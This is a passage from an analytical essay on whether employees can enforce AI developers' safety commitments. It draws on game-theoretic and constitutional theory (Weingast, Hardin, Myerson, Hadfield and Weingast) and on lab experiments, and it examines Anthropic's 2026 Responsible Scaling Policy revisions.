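With repetition alone, leaders still divided and conquered well over half the time. The groups in which a die decided whether play continued are the closest to Weingast's setting, because nobody knew which round would be the last. The chance of another round was 7/8, which serves as a discount factor and is far above the 1/4 that his remedy needs. Restraint was therefore a possible equilibrium, but most of these groups never reached it. Without messages, their leaders transgressed about as often as leaders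 who met new people every round, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

The sessions also varied widely. Leaders transgressed 40% of the time in one of the six sessions that used the die without messages, and at least 93% of the time in each of the other five. Such variation might arise if the same payoffs allowed several stable outcomes, but six sessions are too few to rule out ordinary differences between groups of students.

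Messages reduced transgression in every arrangement, but the most important message was an offer of help from the responder who was profiting. Across the four arrangements with messages, victims said they would resist about 73% of the time and beneficiaries about 32% of the time. Joint resistance followed in 25 of 1,107 cases when only the victim said so, and in 337 of 571 when both did. Beneficiaries who promised to resist were presumably more inclined to do so anyway, so their messages didn't cause all of this difference. But a victim trying to predict joint resistance could still rely on the message from the beneficiary, who had something to lose by resisting.

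Leaders did retaliate against beneficiaries who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader kept transgressing most of the time. In nine of these, the leader began with divide and conquer and only the beneficiary resisted. The leader then made that beneficiary the victim in eight of the nine. In another 13, both responders resisted at first, and the leader then made the beneficiary the victim in ten. Yet resistance by beneficiaries was also closely associated with leaders giving up. Of the 30 games that settled into restraint after at least one attempt at divide and conquer, 26 had included resistance by a beneficiary.

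In a follow-up with 54 of the students, the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels every round so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before. Without messages, resistance by beneficiaries rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance from 8.4% to 24.8%. Fear of retaliation had apparently held back many people who were willing to act against their own short-term interest.

Letting people talk freely had a larger effect. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) replaced simple statements of intention with free-form messages, and joint resistance rose from 15% to 58%. Victims wrote sooner and more vigorously, while beneficiaries more often proposed letting the leader have his way. Cason and Mui attribute most of the increase to the freedom to write anything, rather than to more chances to state an intention.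 Perhaps victims used that freedom to persuade beneficiaries that helping was right, which they couldn't do by sending only a "Y".

Weingast's players are groups, and groups might behave more selfishly than individuals. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, tested this by having a group make each player's decisions. Rates of transgression and resistance were the same as when individuals played, and messages again helped. This gives some support for applying the results to teams and committees, but each group in the experiment acts as a unit, whereas employees decide one by one.

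The leader wins unless both responders act, so neither can leave resistance to the other, whereas members of a large workforce might leave it to their colleagues. In the experiment in *Cooperating to Resist Coercion*, players could free-ride on each other's resistance, and raising the threshold for success hurt resistance substantially. The rates in Cason and Mui's table therefore probably overstate how easily a large workforce could act together without some organisation, though a workforce can do things the students couldn't, such as electing representatives.

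The stakes were also small. Students at Purdue typically earned $25 to $40 for a session of about 50 rounds, so each round was worth less than a dollar. Employees who resist may lose their jobs, but the harm they hope to prevent may also be much greater, so it isn't obvious whether realistic stakes would make resistance more or less common. Because the wording was neutral, the leader also had no published rule to break, so the experiments can't show how much a constitution or a safety framework would help the responders. They are much better evidence that private communication encourages resistance and fear of retaliation discourages it than of how often a company's staff would resist.

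### The people a safety breach would hurt

In the laboratory, the victim holds half of the power needed to stop the leader. The members of the public who would suffer most if a model helped someone build a biological weapon have no such power, because they have no labour or capital to withhold from the developer and any who are customers account for little of its revenue. They are in A's position without A's power to punish, and the people who could punish the leadership are mostly in B's position.

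Weingast's remedy fails in this situation even if everyone is patient. It relies on B defending A because A will later defend B, and the general public can't reciprocate in this way. An engineer who resigns over a skipped test can't expect the people it would have protected to strike when the company later cuts the engineer's pay.

How badly this weakens enforcement depends on the commitment:

| Broken commitment | Who would mainly bear the harm | Who might gain |
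|---|---|---|
| To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon | The public | Staff with shares, investors, and customers waiting for the model |
| To protect a model's weights from theft | Investors, and the public if the thief misuses the model | Staff and customers whom the security measures slow down |
| To protect staff who report problems from retaliation | Staff | The leadership |

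Staff have the strongest selfish reason to defend protections for people who report problems, and the weakest to defend tests meant to protect strangers. So a company might keep its promises to employees quite reliably, but its promises to the public much less so.

Shares can make staff resemble B even more closely, as may have happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when employees had equity at stake. The most relevant evidence comes from accounting. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that firms gave ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances than at other times, and more than comparable firms gave. The sample covered 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). Misreporting firms that were not exposed by whistle-blowers had granted 78% more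 options than those that were. Call and colleagues conclude that firms use options to give staff a reason to keep quiet.

That may be too strong. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* describes the evidence as "largely circumstantial" and calls for more research into employees' motives. For example, a company with an inflated share price might want to pay people in options even if it had never thought about whistle-blowers. The comparison with AI is also loose. False accounts are usually meant to make a company look more valuable, so an employee who exposes them can expect the share price to fall. Skipping a safety test raises the share price only if investors care more about the earlier release than about the added risk of a disaster or a scandal. Employees who own shares and expect a disaster would have a financial reason to object.

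Staff would also be among the victims of a large enough catastrophe, so a breach that endangers everyone looks more like a transgression against both groups than like divide and conquer. But each employee bears only a tiny part of the total harm. Suppose that skipping a test adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and that an engineer values their own life at $10 million. The engineer's expected loss is $100. If an earlier release would add $20,000 to the value of their shares, a selfish engineer would favour it, even though the expected loss to the world is about 80,000 lives. The added risk would have to reach 1 in 500 before the engineer's own expected loss matched the gain. Shared danger can therefore make staff willing to punish a breach, but only if they think that particular breach is very dangerous to them.

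Che and colleagues' theory suggests another reason staff might see their fates as linked to those of outsiders. In their model, an attacker finds it harder to keep two victims divided when his interest in one is more closely correlated with his interest in the other. Employees might similarly reason that leaders who break a promise to the public will break promises to them. But if victims respond unpredictably, a closer link between their fates can sometimes lead to more attacks, because a bystander who is already alarmed needs less proof of danger and the attacker faces less resistance overall.

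The best reason for optimism is that some people care about outsiders, or at least dislike seeing a leader get away with something. Across Cason and Mui's repeated and one-shot games, beneficiaries challenged roughly 10% to 30% of the transgressions that profited them, even though challenging came at a cost to themselves. Such people may be more common at AI developers that recruit staff worried about safety than among university students. However, the students in the experiments could not be fired, whereas a company's leadership can reduce the share of such people over time by dismissing or sidelining its most concerned staff.

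The experiments also suggest how concerned employees at a company might coordinate. Anthropic's promise that employees can report suspected noncompliance anonymously should reduce the fear of retaliation. But colleagues can't learn from an anonymous report how many others are willing to act, and in the laboratory victims rarely succeeded in resisting until a beneficiary offered to join them. Employees could instead sign anonymous pledges to act, which a trusted outsider would reveal and bring into force only once enough people had signed. Nobody would then have to resist alone, and the leadership wouldn't know whom to target while few had signed.

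## Hardin's account: a constitution as a convention that is costly to leave

In Weingast's account, citizens protect their constitution by being ready to resist together. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought constitutions usually last because people have arranged their affairs around the existing rules, and it is hard to get everyone to switch to different ones at the same time. If he was right, a rule can restrain a ruler even when nobody would join a revolt. But this protects only the rules people have actually arranged their affairs around, and in an AI company the safety framework may not be one of them.

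Many philosophers have treated a constitution as a contract that citizens must honour because they agreed to it. Hardin (2014), in *Social Yes; Contract No*, called this theory incoherent, partly because a constitution has no outside enforcer. Nor do actual citizens think that their duties depend on having agreed to anything. Hardin borrowed David Hume's word for what they do, which is to acquiesce. They go along with the rules because that usually serves them better than trying to change them. (Weingast's citizens acquiesce in a different sense, by letting a ruler break the rules.)

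In *Interview with Russell Hardin* (Buarque and Lattman-Weltman, 2013), Hardin distinguished consent from acquiescence. A person who buys a house consents by signing for it. The roughly 40% of Americans who don't vote in an election year acquiesce by living under the winner without fighting the result. He compared them to modern shareholders, who occasionally get a cheque and know little about what the company does.

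On Hardin's view, a constitution coordinates people. Klochko and Ordeshook's *Toward a General Theory of Constitutional Design* quotes his essay "Why a Constitution?" (1989), which calls establishing a constitution "a massive act of coordination" that creates a *convention*, a settled pattern that people follow because others follow it. Levinson calls Hardin's later book, *Liberalism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy* (1999), the most sustained work on this idea. Klochko and Ordeshook point out that it probably matters little whether the US House of Representatives has 435 members or 345, but that we can much more easily imagine the country in danger if the Constitution had said nothing about such things. They trace several early American crises to questions the Constitution did not address, including whether a state could secede.

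### Costs without a punisher

Suppose a town holds its market on Saturdays. Each trader earns 10 if everyone comes on Saturday, and would earn 12 if everyone came on Wednesday. A baker who opens on Wednesday alone earns nothing because his customers are at home, even though nobody fines or criticises him. If a share *q* of the town switches to Wednesdays, a trader earns 12*q* on that day and 10(1 − *q*) on Saturdays, so a trader earns more by moving only when *q* is above 10/22, or about 45%. Saturday could therefore remain market day for centuries even if everyone would prefer Wednesday.

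This is what Hardin meant when he wrote that conventions often impose losses "more or less automatically" on people who go against them. The baker's customers lose nothing and may not know that he opened, whereas in Weingast's game somebody has to decide to punish the ruler and bear a loss to do it.

A president who tried to stay in office for a year after his term ended would face the baker's problem on a much larger scale. Banks wouldn't know whether his officials could still borrow for the Treasury, and officers wouldn't know whether their colleagues would carry out his orders. Many of them might hesitate even if they liked him, because each needs to recognise the same president as everyone else.

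Conventions can also become harder to leave with age. If moving to Wednesday costs each trader 3 for a new lease, the share of the town that has to move first rises from 45% to 59%. Levinson's example is political parties, which shape themselves to an electoral system and then resist changing it. The Antifederalists had fiercely opposed the US Constitution, but they accepted it fairly soon after it took effect, largely because they thought a bad law was better than none. They later won considerable power under it.

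A convention also has to be simple enough for people to know which rule others are following. Klochko and Ordeshook write that "complex rules cannot coordinate." Young people can follow a norm of giving up their bus seats to old women, but they couldn't follow one that specified ages, distances and the weight of the woman's shopping, even if it were fairer.

### Expected revolt and inertia

Both theories can explain why a constitution lasts, and a country may have both kinds of protection. A hypothetical case can help tell them apart. A popular wartime president wants to imprison suspected traitors without a hearing and to postpone the next election. Most citizens would forgive him for either.

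If Weingast's mechanism were the only protection, neither limit would hold, because the president could expect no joint resistance. On Hardin's account, the limit on postponing elections is more secure than the limit on imprisoning people without a hearing. Such imprisonment requires only jailers and a few judges to act differently, whereas postponing an election disrupts the plans of every candidate, party and local election office and leaves everyone unsure who holds office when the old terms end.

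Abraham Lincoln's presidency is a rough real-world version of this case. He suspended habeas corpus during the Civil War, at first without the approval of Congress. In August 1864 he privately expected to lose the coming election, but it took place in November as scheduled. Levinson notes more generally that a president who disregards habeas corpus is a real threat, while one who suspends elections is hardly imaginable. The outcome in 1864 fits Hardin's account, but it doesn't refute Weingast's. Northerners who tolerated the suspension of habeas corpus might have revolted over a cancelled election, and Lincoln may have known it.

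The theories also differ about new rules. In Weingast's game, a published limit can deter a ruler from its first day if each group knows the others have read it. Hardin wrote that a constitution must be stable for a while before it produces the conventions that protect it. His account therefore implies that a promise made last month has little protection, and that an old rule people follow without remembering why is more secure. But Levinson warns that old rules fit their circumstances less and less, so age alone doesn't make a constitution secure.

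The two theories predict different outcomes if a company's leadership shuts down the internal channels where staff talk to one another. Weingast's theory predicts more breaches, because staff could no longer tell whether their colleagues would resist. Under Hardin's theory, a commitment already part of everyone's working routine should hold about as well as before.

### What a company's staff are coordinated on

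There is a simple way to find out whether inertia protects a safety framework: ask what staff would have to reorganise if the document vanished tomorrow. The same question can be put about other things in the company. For a typical AI developer, the answers might look like this:

| What vanishes | What staff would have to reorganise |
|---|---|
| The chief executive | Who settles disputes between teams, who deals with investors, and whose promises about projects still count |
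| The release date of the next model | Training schedules, computing budgets, marketing and commitments to customers |
| The employees' shares | Household finances, and many people's plans to stay or leave |
| A safety test that every release must pass | The release process and the work of the testing team |
| The published framework, with all routines left in place | Perhaps nothing until the next disputed release |

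These answers are guesses, but employees could check them at their own company. If they are roughly right, inertia strongly protects the chief executive, the product plan and the share price, but does very little to protect the published framework. Frameworks are also long and technical, which makes them poor conventions by Klochko and Ordeshook's standard. Developers rewrite them so often that staff have little time to build habits around any one version.

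The fourth row is more encouraging. If engineers can't release a model until the testing team has entered its results, then skipping the test means changing software, schedules and several people's jobs. A developer that wants to bind itself could therefore do more by building its commitments into everyday work than by wording them more strongly. But inertia would keep the test running without protecting its purpose, since the team could go on testing for years while the leadership raised the score that counts as dangerous.

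Louis Michael Seidman, a constitutional lawyer, raised a related doubt about Levinson's work in a 2012 review for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship. Levinson had described how habits, investments and vested interests keep political arrangements stable. Seidman replied that these forces work against tyranny and chaos with or without a constitution, so they don't show that the constitution itself has any effect. Likewise, if staff would run a safety framework's tests anyway, the fact that they run them may not show that the framework has any effect. But the framework may have helped start the habit, and new employees may learn the habit from it.

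Hardin's mechanism is weaker in a company than in a country because a chief executive can announce a new procedure to the whole staff in one meeting, and each employee will expect the others to follow it. Moving the market to Wednesday, by contrast, requires thousands of townspeople to change their plans together, and no one can simply tell them to.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, uses a small game to explain where such authority comes from. Pairs of peasants keep arriving at the same ripe field, and each peasant has to claim the harvest or give way. The same game applies to two research teams that want the same computing cluster. Suppose a team gets 5 if it claims the cluster and the other gives way, and 0 if it gives way itself. If both claim it, each loses 2. If the chief executive names one team, the other expects that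 team to claim the cluster. It then gives way without being threatened, because 0 is better than −2.

Following the same leader is therefore a convention that settles many other disputes, and losing the leader would reopen them all at once. This may partly explain why OpenAI's staff rallied to their chief executive in November 2023. So employees may have a practical reason to stand by a leader who has broken a safety commitment, even if they wish he had kept it.

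### A court that can bring the leader down

Myerson's main model shows why a ruler can recruit more supporters if they can bring him down. In the model, a ruler collects income from an island until a challenger defeats him. He needs captains to fight for him whenever a challenger arrives, and he promises them a share of the income.

One of Myerson's examples shows how hard it is for the ruler to be believed. The island yields 90 a year, and a challenger arrives once every five years on average. The ruler and each challenger have 30 captains, and each of the ruler's captains needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. That comes to 75 a year, which leaves the ruler 15. By Myerson's formulas, ruling on these terms is worth 100 to him, counting future income at a discount. What he could gain by cheating depends on how the captains can respond:

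- If they can only refuse to fight for him next time, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives. That is worth 360, so he cheats.
- If they can bring him down at once, cheating is worth nothing, so he pays.

Captains who foresee this won't fight for a ruler they can't remove. A leader with strong rivals therefore needs a court, a place where his supporters meet, learn how he has treated each of them, and can depose him if he cheats one.

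The example suggests that a threat to leave before the next big project may not restrain a chief executive who can profit greatly in the meantime. Staff would need to be able to remove him soon after a breach. A company's board formally holds that power, and most of its members don't do the work he depends on. Employees have it only if the board or the investors would yield to their demands.

Myerson's court also protects the wrong people for AI safety purposes. It enforces the leader's promises to its members, but he can cheat people they regard as outsiders, such as the general public, without losing the members' trust.

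But Myerson allows that supporters can enforce any limit if they would treat a violation of it as a sign that the leader can't be trusted. He thinks this could happen with a formal constitution, especially if the leader regularly promised to obey it while he was winning their support. Suppose a researcher turned down a better-paid job because a developer had promised to test its models thoroughly. If the developer skips the tests, it has broken its word to that researcher as well as to the public. This seems the most plausible way for employees' self-interest to protect outsiders.

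It works only while enough of the staff joined for that reason. In Myerson's model, the courtiers have to watch over the leader's recruiting, because a leader who could freely replace his old supporters would have no reason to reward them. Employees rarely have such control over hiring. A growing developer may hire thousands of people who came for the pay or the technical work, and they won't feel cheated by a skipped test. The staff's shared view of what counts as betrayal could then change without the leadership dismissing a single safety-minded researcher.

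The analogy is also weak because Myerson's captains have nobody else to appeal to, whereas an employee whose employer withholds his salary can sue. A chief executive can therefore make believable promises about pay without giving staff any power over him. He would need something like Myerson's court only for promises that judges won't enforce, and he might recruit well enough without making those believable.

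### Guardians and promises

A company whose promises are easy to break can appoint a guardian for them, such as OpenAI's board committee that can delay a release. Levinson asks why such a guardian should be any more stable than the promise it guards. A leadership strong enough to break the promise may also be strong enough to overrule the committee, replace its members or abolish it. Levinson complains that political scientists often credit courts, federalism and independent central banks with making governments keep their promises, without explaining why governments leave those institutions alone.

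Hardin's own answer is that a body which makes many decisions can be easier to sustain than any one of its decisions. In his example, hostile camps in a university faculty can't agree on whom to hire, but they may still accept the choices of an appointments committee, including some that a majority dislikes. Without the committee they would have to fight over every post, and each camp expects it to choose some of the people that camp most wants. Nobody knows exactly what the committee will decide in future, so the losers in one round can't be sure a different system would suit them better.

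A committee that reviews every model release might survive in the same way. A team whose launch the committee delays this month will want its approval next month, and may be glad when it stops another team from releasing something that would embarrass the company. By contrast, a promise to pause development if a model reaches a certain level of danger applies to one rare event, and when that event comes, everybody can see who will lose from keeping the promise. Levinson's argument therefore gives a developer some reason to rely on standing review bodies as well as on specific promises about what it will do in an emergency.

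The argument is weakest in that same emergency. Losing once is tolerable when many more decisions of similar importance will follow, but a single release could be worth more to a company than all the committee's other decisions combined. Levinson similarly observes that officials follow the text of the US Constitution closely on low-stakes matters, such as the minimum age for a president, but tend to find interpretations that avoid it when the stakes are high. A company might likewise follow its safety framework's schedule for publishing reports but not a requirement that would make it give up a lead over its rivals.

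A committee can also last without remaining a good guardian. In Levinson's faculty, the committee tends to hire people who share its preferences, and they then support it. A company's leaders often have a say in who sits on the committee, so they can change its judgment without abolishing it. Levinson thinks institutions can outlive their original purposes because the forces that keep them in place have little to do with those purposes.

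Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replied that Levinson had left out morality. Drawing on Aristotle, he argued that people uphold a constitution partly because they feel obliged to be ruled by their community's judgment of the public good. The 1864 election partly supports him. Lincoln told a crowd afterwards that there could be no free government without elections, and that a rebellion able to force the country to postpone one could fairly claim to have conquered it already. He had let the election go ahead when he expected to lose, which is stronger evidence than a speech he had every reason to give after winning.

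Chafetz's argument applies only partly to companies. A company's leadership writes its safety framework, so the framework isn't a community's judgment of the public good. But morality should matter more in a company than in a country. Hardin told Buarque and Lattman-Weltman that morality would have a larger role in politics if constitutions were contracts, because people who agree to do something take on a moral burden to do it. Most citizens never agreed to their constitution, but the executives who published a safety framework chose to make its promises, and some of them presumably feel bound by it. Employees who arrived later are more like Hardin's citizens, and may have acquiesced in the framework without much thought.

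Even people with sincere moral motives may not want to keep the commitment. Levinson points out that people who want to do right won't always put obeying the rules above their other moral aims, and that Lincoln put saving the Union above the constitutional limits on his power. Many people still think he was right. An executive who believes that a more reckless rival is about to build the same system could likewise feel morally justified in breaking a safety commitment, and employees who share that belief would not want to punish the breach.

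## Deciding what counts as a breach

Employees who would all resist a breach may still fail to act if they can't agree that one has happened. Suppose a developer promises "adequate" security before it trains a more dangerous model, then hires two security engineers and starts training. Some staff think this is enough, while others think the company has broken its promise. An engineer who thinks the promise was broken can't tell how many colleagues agree, and so may keep quiet.

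In Weingast's game, everybody recognises the leader's transgressions. Hadfield and Weingast dropped this assumption in a model they first published in 2012. They asked what people who disagree about right and wrong would need to punish anyone together.

### Two buyers and a seller

In the model, one seller trades repeatedly with two buyers. Sometimes the seller can gain by doing something that may harm a buyer, such as delivering late. Each buyer has their own view of which acts break the contract, and nobody else can observe that view. Both buyers see everything the seller does, but they can't talk to each other, and they can punish the seller only by not buying for one period.

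The seller is deterred from cheating only if both buyers would boycott him. Suppose he earns 4 on each honest sale and can gain an extra 6 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer stays away next time, the seller loses 4 and is still 2 ahead. If both stay away, he loses 8 and ends up 2 worse off than if he had been honest.

A buyer who feels cheated therefore needs help from the other buyer, who may not think the seller did anything wrong. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a *classification institution*, a public body or source that labels acts as breaches or not. Examples include a court and the Law Speaker, a legal authority in medieval Iceland. Such an institution works without police if both buyers consult it, each knows that the other does, and both boycott the seller whenever it announces a breach.

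But boycotting means going without the goods, so a buyer will follow the labels only if a boycott stops the seller from doing things that the buyer herself minds. Suppose a boycott lowers her payoff by 3, and the acts she regards as breaches lower it by an average of 1 per period. Her discount factor is 0.9. If the institution labels a share *r* of those acts as breaches, deterring them raises her payoff by *r* in every later period, which is worth 9*r* today. She gains by boycotting if *r* is above 1/3.

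Suppose one institution labels as breaches 80% of the acts that buyer A minds but only 20% of those that buyer B minds. A would follow its labels but B wouldn't, so the seller can cheat them both. A second institution labels only 40% of the acts each buyer minds, but both buyers would follow it, so together they can deter those acts. Buyer A is therefore better off with the second institution, even though it covers half as many of the acts she minds.

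Hadfield and Weingast call this requirement *universality*, but it covers only people whose help is needed to punish a breach. The institution could ignore the concerns of a third buyer whose boycott made no difference. The general public is in that buyer's position with an AI developer. A framework that deals only with catastrophic risks might cover what safety researchers care about but omit most of what product engineers care about. If a successful protest needs both groups of employees, adding promises that matter to the engineers could make the whole document easier to enforce.

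### What punishers need from the labels

Hadfield and Weingast derive the other attributes of a good classification institution from what a buyer has to work out before she boycotts:

- **Publicity.** She has to know the verdict and know that the other buyer knows it too.
- **Clarity and a single authority.** Both buyers must reach the same answer, so the rules can't contradict each other, and somebody whom everyone recognises must settle doubtful cases.
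- **Stability.** She pays for the boycott now and gets her reward in later periods, so the rules have to last long enough for her to collect it.
- **Prospectivity.** The seller must be able to learn what counts as a breach before he acts, and later verdicts must follow from the rules already published.
- **Generality.** Nobody can list every possible act in advance, so people must be able to apply the rules to new cases.
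- **Neutral reasoning.** She can't predict verdicts that depend on who makes them or who stands to gain.
- **Public reasons and an open process.** She may be the only person who knows how an act harmed her, so she needs a chance to present evidence. Published reasons then help both buyers predict the next verdict.

Legal philosophers had drawn up similar lists, often because they thought law ought to respect people's dignity. Hadfield and Weingast derive theirs from what self-interested punishers would need. On their account, a secret or unexplained verdict fails because nobody can use it to coordinate punishment. OpenAI's board gave its staff little to coordinate on when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 without explaining what he had done.

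The model allows for little ambiguity in the rules. A buyer who is fairly sure how to read a rule must also be fairly sure that the other buyer and the seller read it the same way. If four staff groups each recognise a breach 80% of the time, independently of one another, all four will recognise the same breach only 41% of the time. A group that is certain it has seen a breach may then hold back because it doubts that the others saw it too.

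### How a safety framework scores

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, can be scored against this list:

| Attribute | Wording or practice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anthropic publishes the policy, and its risk reports with some redactions | Good for the rules, partial for the facts |
| Clarity | In some situations Anthropic must make a "strong argument" that it has contained catastrophic risk | Poor |
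| Single authority | The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" | Good |
| Stability | Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026 | Poor |
| Prospectivity | Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect | Fair |
| Generality | The capability thresholds apply to any model that reaches them | Good |
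| Neutral reasoning | The officer who interprets the policy works for the company | Poor |
| Public reasons and an open process | Staff can report a suspected breach, and Anthropic "may provide public notice" of a serious one | Partial |

The scores for clarity and neutrality matter most. Anthropic admits that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Its promise to delay a model when it leads the field lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so an employee trying to prove a breach would have to show what the company's leaders believed. OpenAI's promise to minimise risks "sufficiently" is just as open to dispute.

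In most cases, the company, which is the seller in Hadfield and Weingast's terms, also appoints the people who make the final decision on whether it has kept its commitments. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment was adequate. If the case for going ahead relied heavily on the argument that other companies' models already posed similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also had to approve it.

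A review that Anthropic published in October 2024 illustrates how a company judges its own compliance. Besides the late evaluations, Anthropic listed three other departures from its policy. It had replaced some of the specified tests of models' autonomy, although one reading of the policy required amending it first. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it hadn't designed its evaluations to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic concluded that none of this posed more than minimal risk, and in three of the four cases its remedy included changing the policy.

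Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, and its assessment of the risk may well have been right. But employees and customers who read about the breaches also read that they were harmless and that the company had dealt with them. It is hard to imagine anyone organising a protest on that basis, or knowing what to do if the company had wrongly judged a more serious lapse to be harmless.

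Employees also need to be informed, because they are best able to act quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. By July it was promising complete reports to at least 200 employees and "minimally-redacted" ones to the other cleared staff. There may be good security reasons for the change, and 200 informed employees could still start a protest, but their colleagues would have to take some of the evidence on trust.

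### The February 2026 revision

A clear, neutral way to classify breaches would still be of little use if the company could change a rule before breaking it. The best-known case is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, on February 24, 2026.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system of safety levels in its original 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, was more specific. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another model as capable. If a model already in training reached that level, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security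 Standard", its stronger set of protections. It could use stopgap measures that gave the same assurance, but if none was good enough, it would withdraw the model from customers or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights.

Version 3.0 made any delay depend on competitors. The difference is easiest to see by supposing that Anthropic has a highly capable model and can't yet provide the safeguards it needs:

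| Competitors | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close behind | Pause | Delay as needed |
| All those close behind have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic can match them |
| One is close behind with weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements | No promise to delay |

The bottom row matters most, since a developer in a close race will often have at least one less careful rival. Even the old promise had an exception for this case, in a footnote to version 2.2. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, it no longer needed to invoke an exception.

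Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly on AI safety than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security able to withstand the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". It could have defined the future safeguards in a way that was easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the policy's purpose.

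These reasons rested on an argument about competition. If careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the more flexible policy as better than being tied to the mast, an image that also suggests the case against the change. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. Similarly, a safety commitment that gives way when competition gets intense may fail in the very situation it was written for.

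In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep one. Anthropic's reasons for wanting a different rule seem fairly strong to the extent that the old one demanded the impossible. They are weaker as a defence of making the original promise, because anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not pause.

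### Why a permitted change is hard to punish

If Anthropic had trained a model in January 2026 without safeguards that version 2.2 required, an employee could have quoted the sentence the company violated. If Anthropic trained the same model in April, with a careless competitor close behind, the danger to the public would be the same, but the employee would have no such sentence to quote.

The employee could object to the amendment instead, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the leadership and the board to change any part of the policy. Hadfield and Weingast discuss the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between rules about conduct and rules about how to make, change and enforce those rules. National constitutions usually make their most important limits harder to change than ordinary laws. Anthropic's policy had a rule of the second kind, but it made the promise to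 pause no harder to change than the schedule for evaluations.

The timing also made a protest harder. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels, so by its account no model was running without the promised safeguards. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed it. A suspicious employee might have thought the company was dropping a rule it would soon have to obey. But crossing that threshold would have required a written safety argument, not a pause, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so a more trusting employee could conclude that the company was replacing a rule that no longer worked.

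Unlike a hidden breach, the revision became known to everyone on the same day. That made the policy change common knowledge, but staff could not act together without also agreeing that it was a betrayal, which was not common knowledge. An employee who felt betrayed had no neutral verdict to cite and could reasonably fear being in a small minority.

Smaller revisions can also matter, even though few people would resign over a definition. Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads applies only to "highly capable" models, so changing the definition of that term changes when the promise applies. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic explained that this referred to the overall pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. It called the April revision "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged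 "some substantive changes". The July version added that a model wouldn't qualify if the overall pace was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Forbidding revisions wouldn't help. Hadfield and Weingast argue that no institution can foresee every case, so its rules must be able to change in response to new information. They require that people can predict how the rules will develop from what is already public. The February revision only partly meets this requirement. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and the footnote about careless competitors hinted at the new approach. But a reader of version 2.2 would have expected an exception that Anthropic had to justify when the time came, not the removal of the general promise.

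A waiting period would probably help more. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. It announced version 3.0 on the day that version came into force, so outsiders had less than a day to respond. If any change that weakened the policy had to wait 60 days, employees could find out what their colleagues thought while the old promise still applied. The company could still strengthen its rules at once, but someone independent would have to decide which changes weakened them. Anthropic has accepted a mild version of this principle for its safety roadmap, saying it will "strive" not to make the goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them.

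### Outside scorers

If the company can't judge its own conduct neutrally, perhaps an outsider can. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action on AI risk, publishes an index of developers' safety practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and three companies failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

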